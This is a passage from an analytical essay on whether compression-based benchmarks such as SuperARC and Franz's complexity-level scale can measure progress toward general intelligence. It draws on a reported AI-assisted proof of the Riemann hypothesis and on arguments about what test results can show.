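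The other reading is that the compression tests miss what matters. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding either seems to take a high degree of abstraction. If a test of abstraction gives a very low score to a system that can do this, it is natural to conclude that the test is flawed.

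The strongest objection to this reading is that a person was involved. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that Claude could not have produced the proof alone. It also argues that the result does not mean general intelligence has arrived, since a general intelligence would not have needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Marcus also calls the proof inelegant, citing a length of 250,000 pages, but Alpöge said the next day that this figure was a joke.

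Alpöge's guidance explains only part of the achievement. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. Even so, Claude worked with a mathematician and a proof checker, so the achievement does not show what it would have done without them. SuperARC's results, in turn, do not show what a model can do with such help.

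How far the ability extends beyond mathematics is also uncertain. Understanding AI suggests that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A compression task is much easier to test than a wedding plan, because a computer can run the program and count its length. If Yudkowsky is right, models should master compression once developers train them for it, and low scores would reflect a lack of training or tools more than a permanent limit.

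No published result shows how the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis performs on SuperARC's tasks, so the choice between the readings rests on indirect evidence. The shorter versions of the proof are strong evidence that the newest models can compress to some extent. More plausibly, tests that use short sequences and allow no tools measure a narrow skill that training did little to reward.

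### Progress as a complexity level

In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) wanted a scale that would show whether research was halfway to general intelligence or 10% of the way. Franz quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who can report steady progress all the way to the top. In Franz's view, this happened because researchers kept solving complex but narrow problems, such as chess, with methods that did not extend to anything else.

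Franz proposes starting with simple problems and solving all of them before moving up. A system's progress is then the complexity level up to which it can solve every problem. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a level L and list every binary program with up to L digits.
2. Run each program for a limited number of steps and save its output.
3. For each output, note the program with the lowest Levin complexity, the measure of difficulty in the C-test.
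4. Ask the system to write a short program for each output, and compare it with the best one.
5. When the system does almost perfectly, raise L.

The score on one output is the share of the possible saving that the system achieved:

r = (length of the output − length of the system's program) ÷ (length of the output − length of the best program)

Suppose an output has 1,000 bits and the best program for it has 200. A system that finds a 600-bit program saves 400 of a possible 800 bits and scores 0.5. One that copies the output saves nothing and scores 0. Unlike a plain compression rate, this score is 1 for the best possible answer, however regular the output is. The formula breaks down when the best program is as long as the output, because no bits can be saved, so a tester would have to leave out very short outputs.

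This design has advantages over SuperARC and the KoLMogorov Test as a measure of progress. The tester knows the best program within the time limit, so a model can get a perfect score and the tester can recognise it. A model that handles only a few kinds of pattern also can't score highly at any level, because the test at that level includes every kind of pattern that a program of that size can produce.

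Only low levels are practical, because there are already about two trillion programs with up to 40 digits. Franz accepts this limit because the list only has to provide test cases, and the system should find its answers by a better method than trying every program.

The rule that a system must solve everything at a level is so strict that it could give the newest models strangely low levels. A very short program could have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by trying every possible Lean file in order of length, but it would have taken unimaginably long. If the 76,000-line version averages 30 characters a line, it has over two million characters, and the search would count as a problem of millions of bits on Levin's measure. A system that helped to find such a proof might still fail on some odd sequence from a 25-digit program, which would put its level below 25.

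People would probably have a low level for the same reason, since even Legg and Veness could not understand many of their own random programs. Franz thinks that people are good at simple, very diverse tasks, but nobody has measured the level up to which people can solve every task.

Franz's scale also has no upper end, so it cannot show what fraction of the scale a system has covered. It measures how far a system has risen from the bottom, in units with a clear meaning. Going from level 20 to 30 multiplies the work of a blind search by about 1,000, as does going from 30 to 40. To convert this into a distance from general intelligence, someone would have to choose the level at which general intelligence begins, and the obvious way to choose it is to test people.

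### Whether any benchmark can show general intelligence

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* raises a more basic objection, which applies to any test. A generally intelligent system would pass, but a system that passes isn't necessarily generally intelligent. Assuming that it is would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The system may have used a method that works only on that test, and its answers don't show which method it used.

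The paper illustrates the difference between methods with a puzzle. A draughts board has 32 red and 32 black squares, and two red squares are cut from opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? One could try every arrangement and find that none works, or notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while 32 black squares and 30 red ones are left. Both methods give the answer "no", but only the second shows at once that the same puzzle on a much larger board is also impossible.

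The objection is logically correct, but test results can be evidence without being proof. Suppose a system with general ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a specialised one 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the system is general rather than specialised. If the answers have leaked and specialised systems also pass 90% of the time, a pass is no evidence of general ability. A tester can strengthen the evidence by varying the problem, since the system that tries every arrangement would fail on a larger board.

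The same paper argues that closeness to general intelligence cannot be measured quantitatively, because general intelligence includes working out what the problem is and recognising a solution. It also argues that current models cannot solve problems that need a new insight unless someone has already published the answer. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this second claim. It does little to weaken the claim about measurement, because Riemann had posed the problem and Lean could check the solution.

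Low scores support a different inference from high ones. If every generally intelligent system would pass a test, then a system that fails it is not generally intelligent. But for human-agnostic tests, it is often doubtful that every such system would pass. The people in Insa Cabrera's experiment did no better than Q-learning, and nobody concluded that they lacked general intelligence. Until people have taken a compression test under the same conditions as the models, a model's failure on it cannot show that the model lacks something general intelligence requires.
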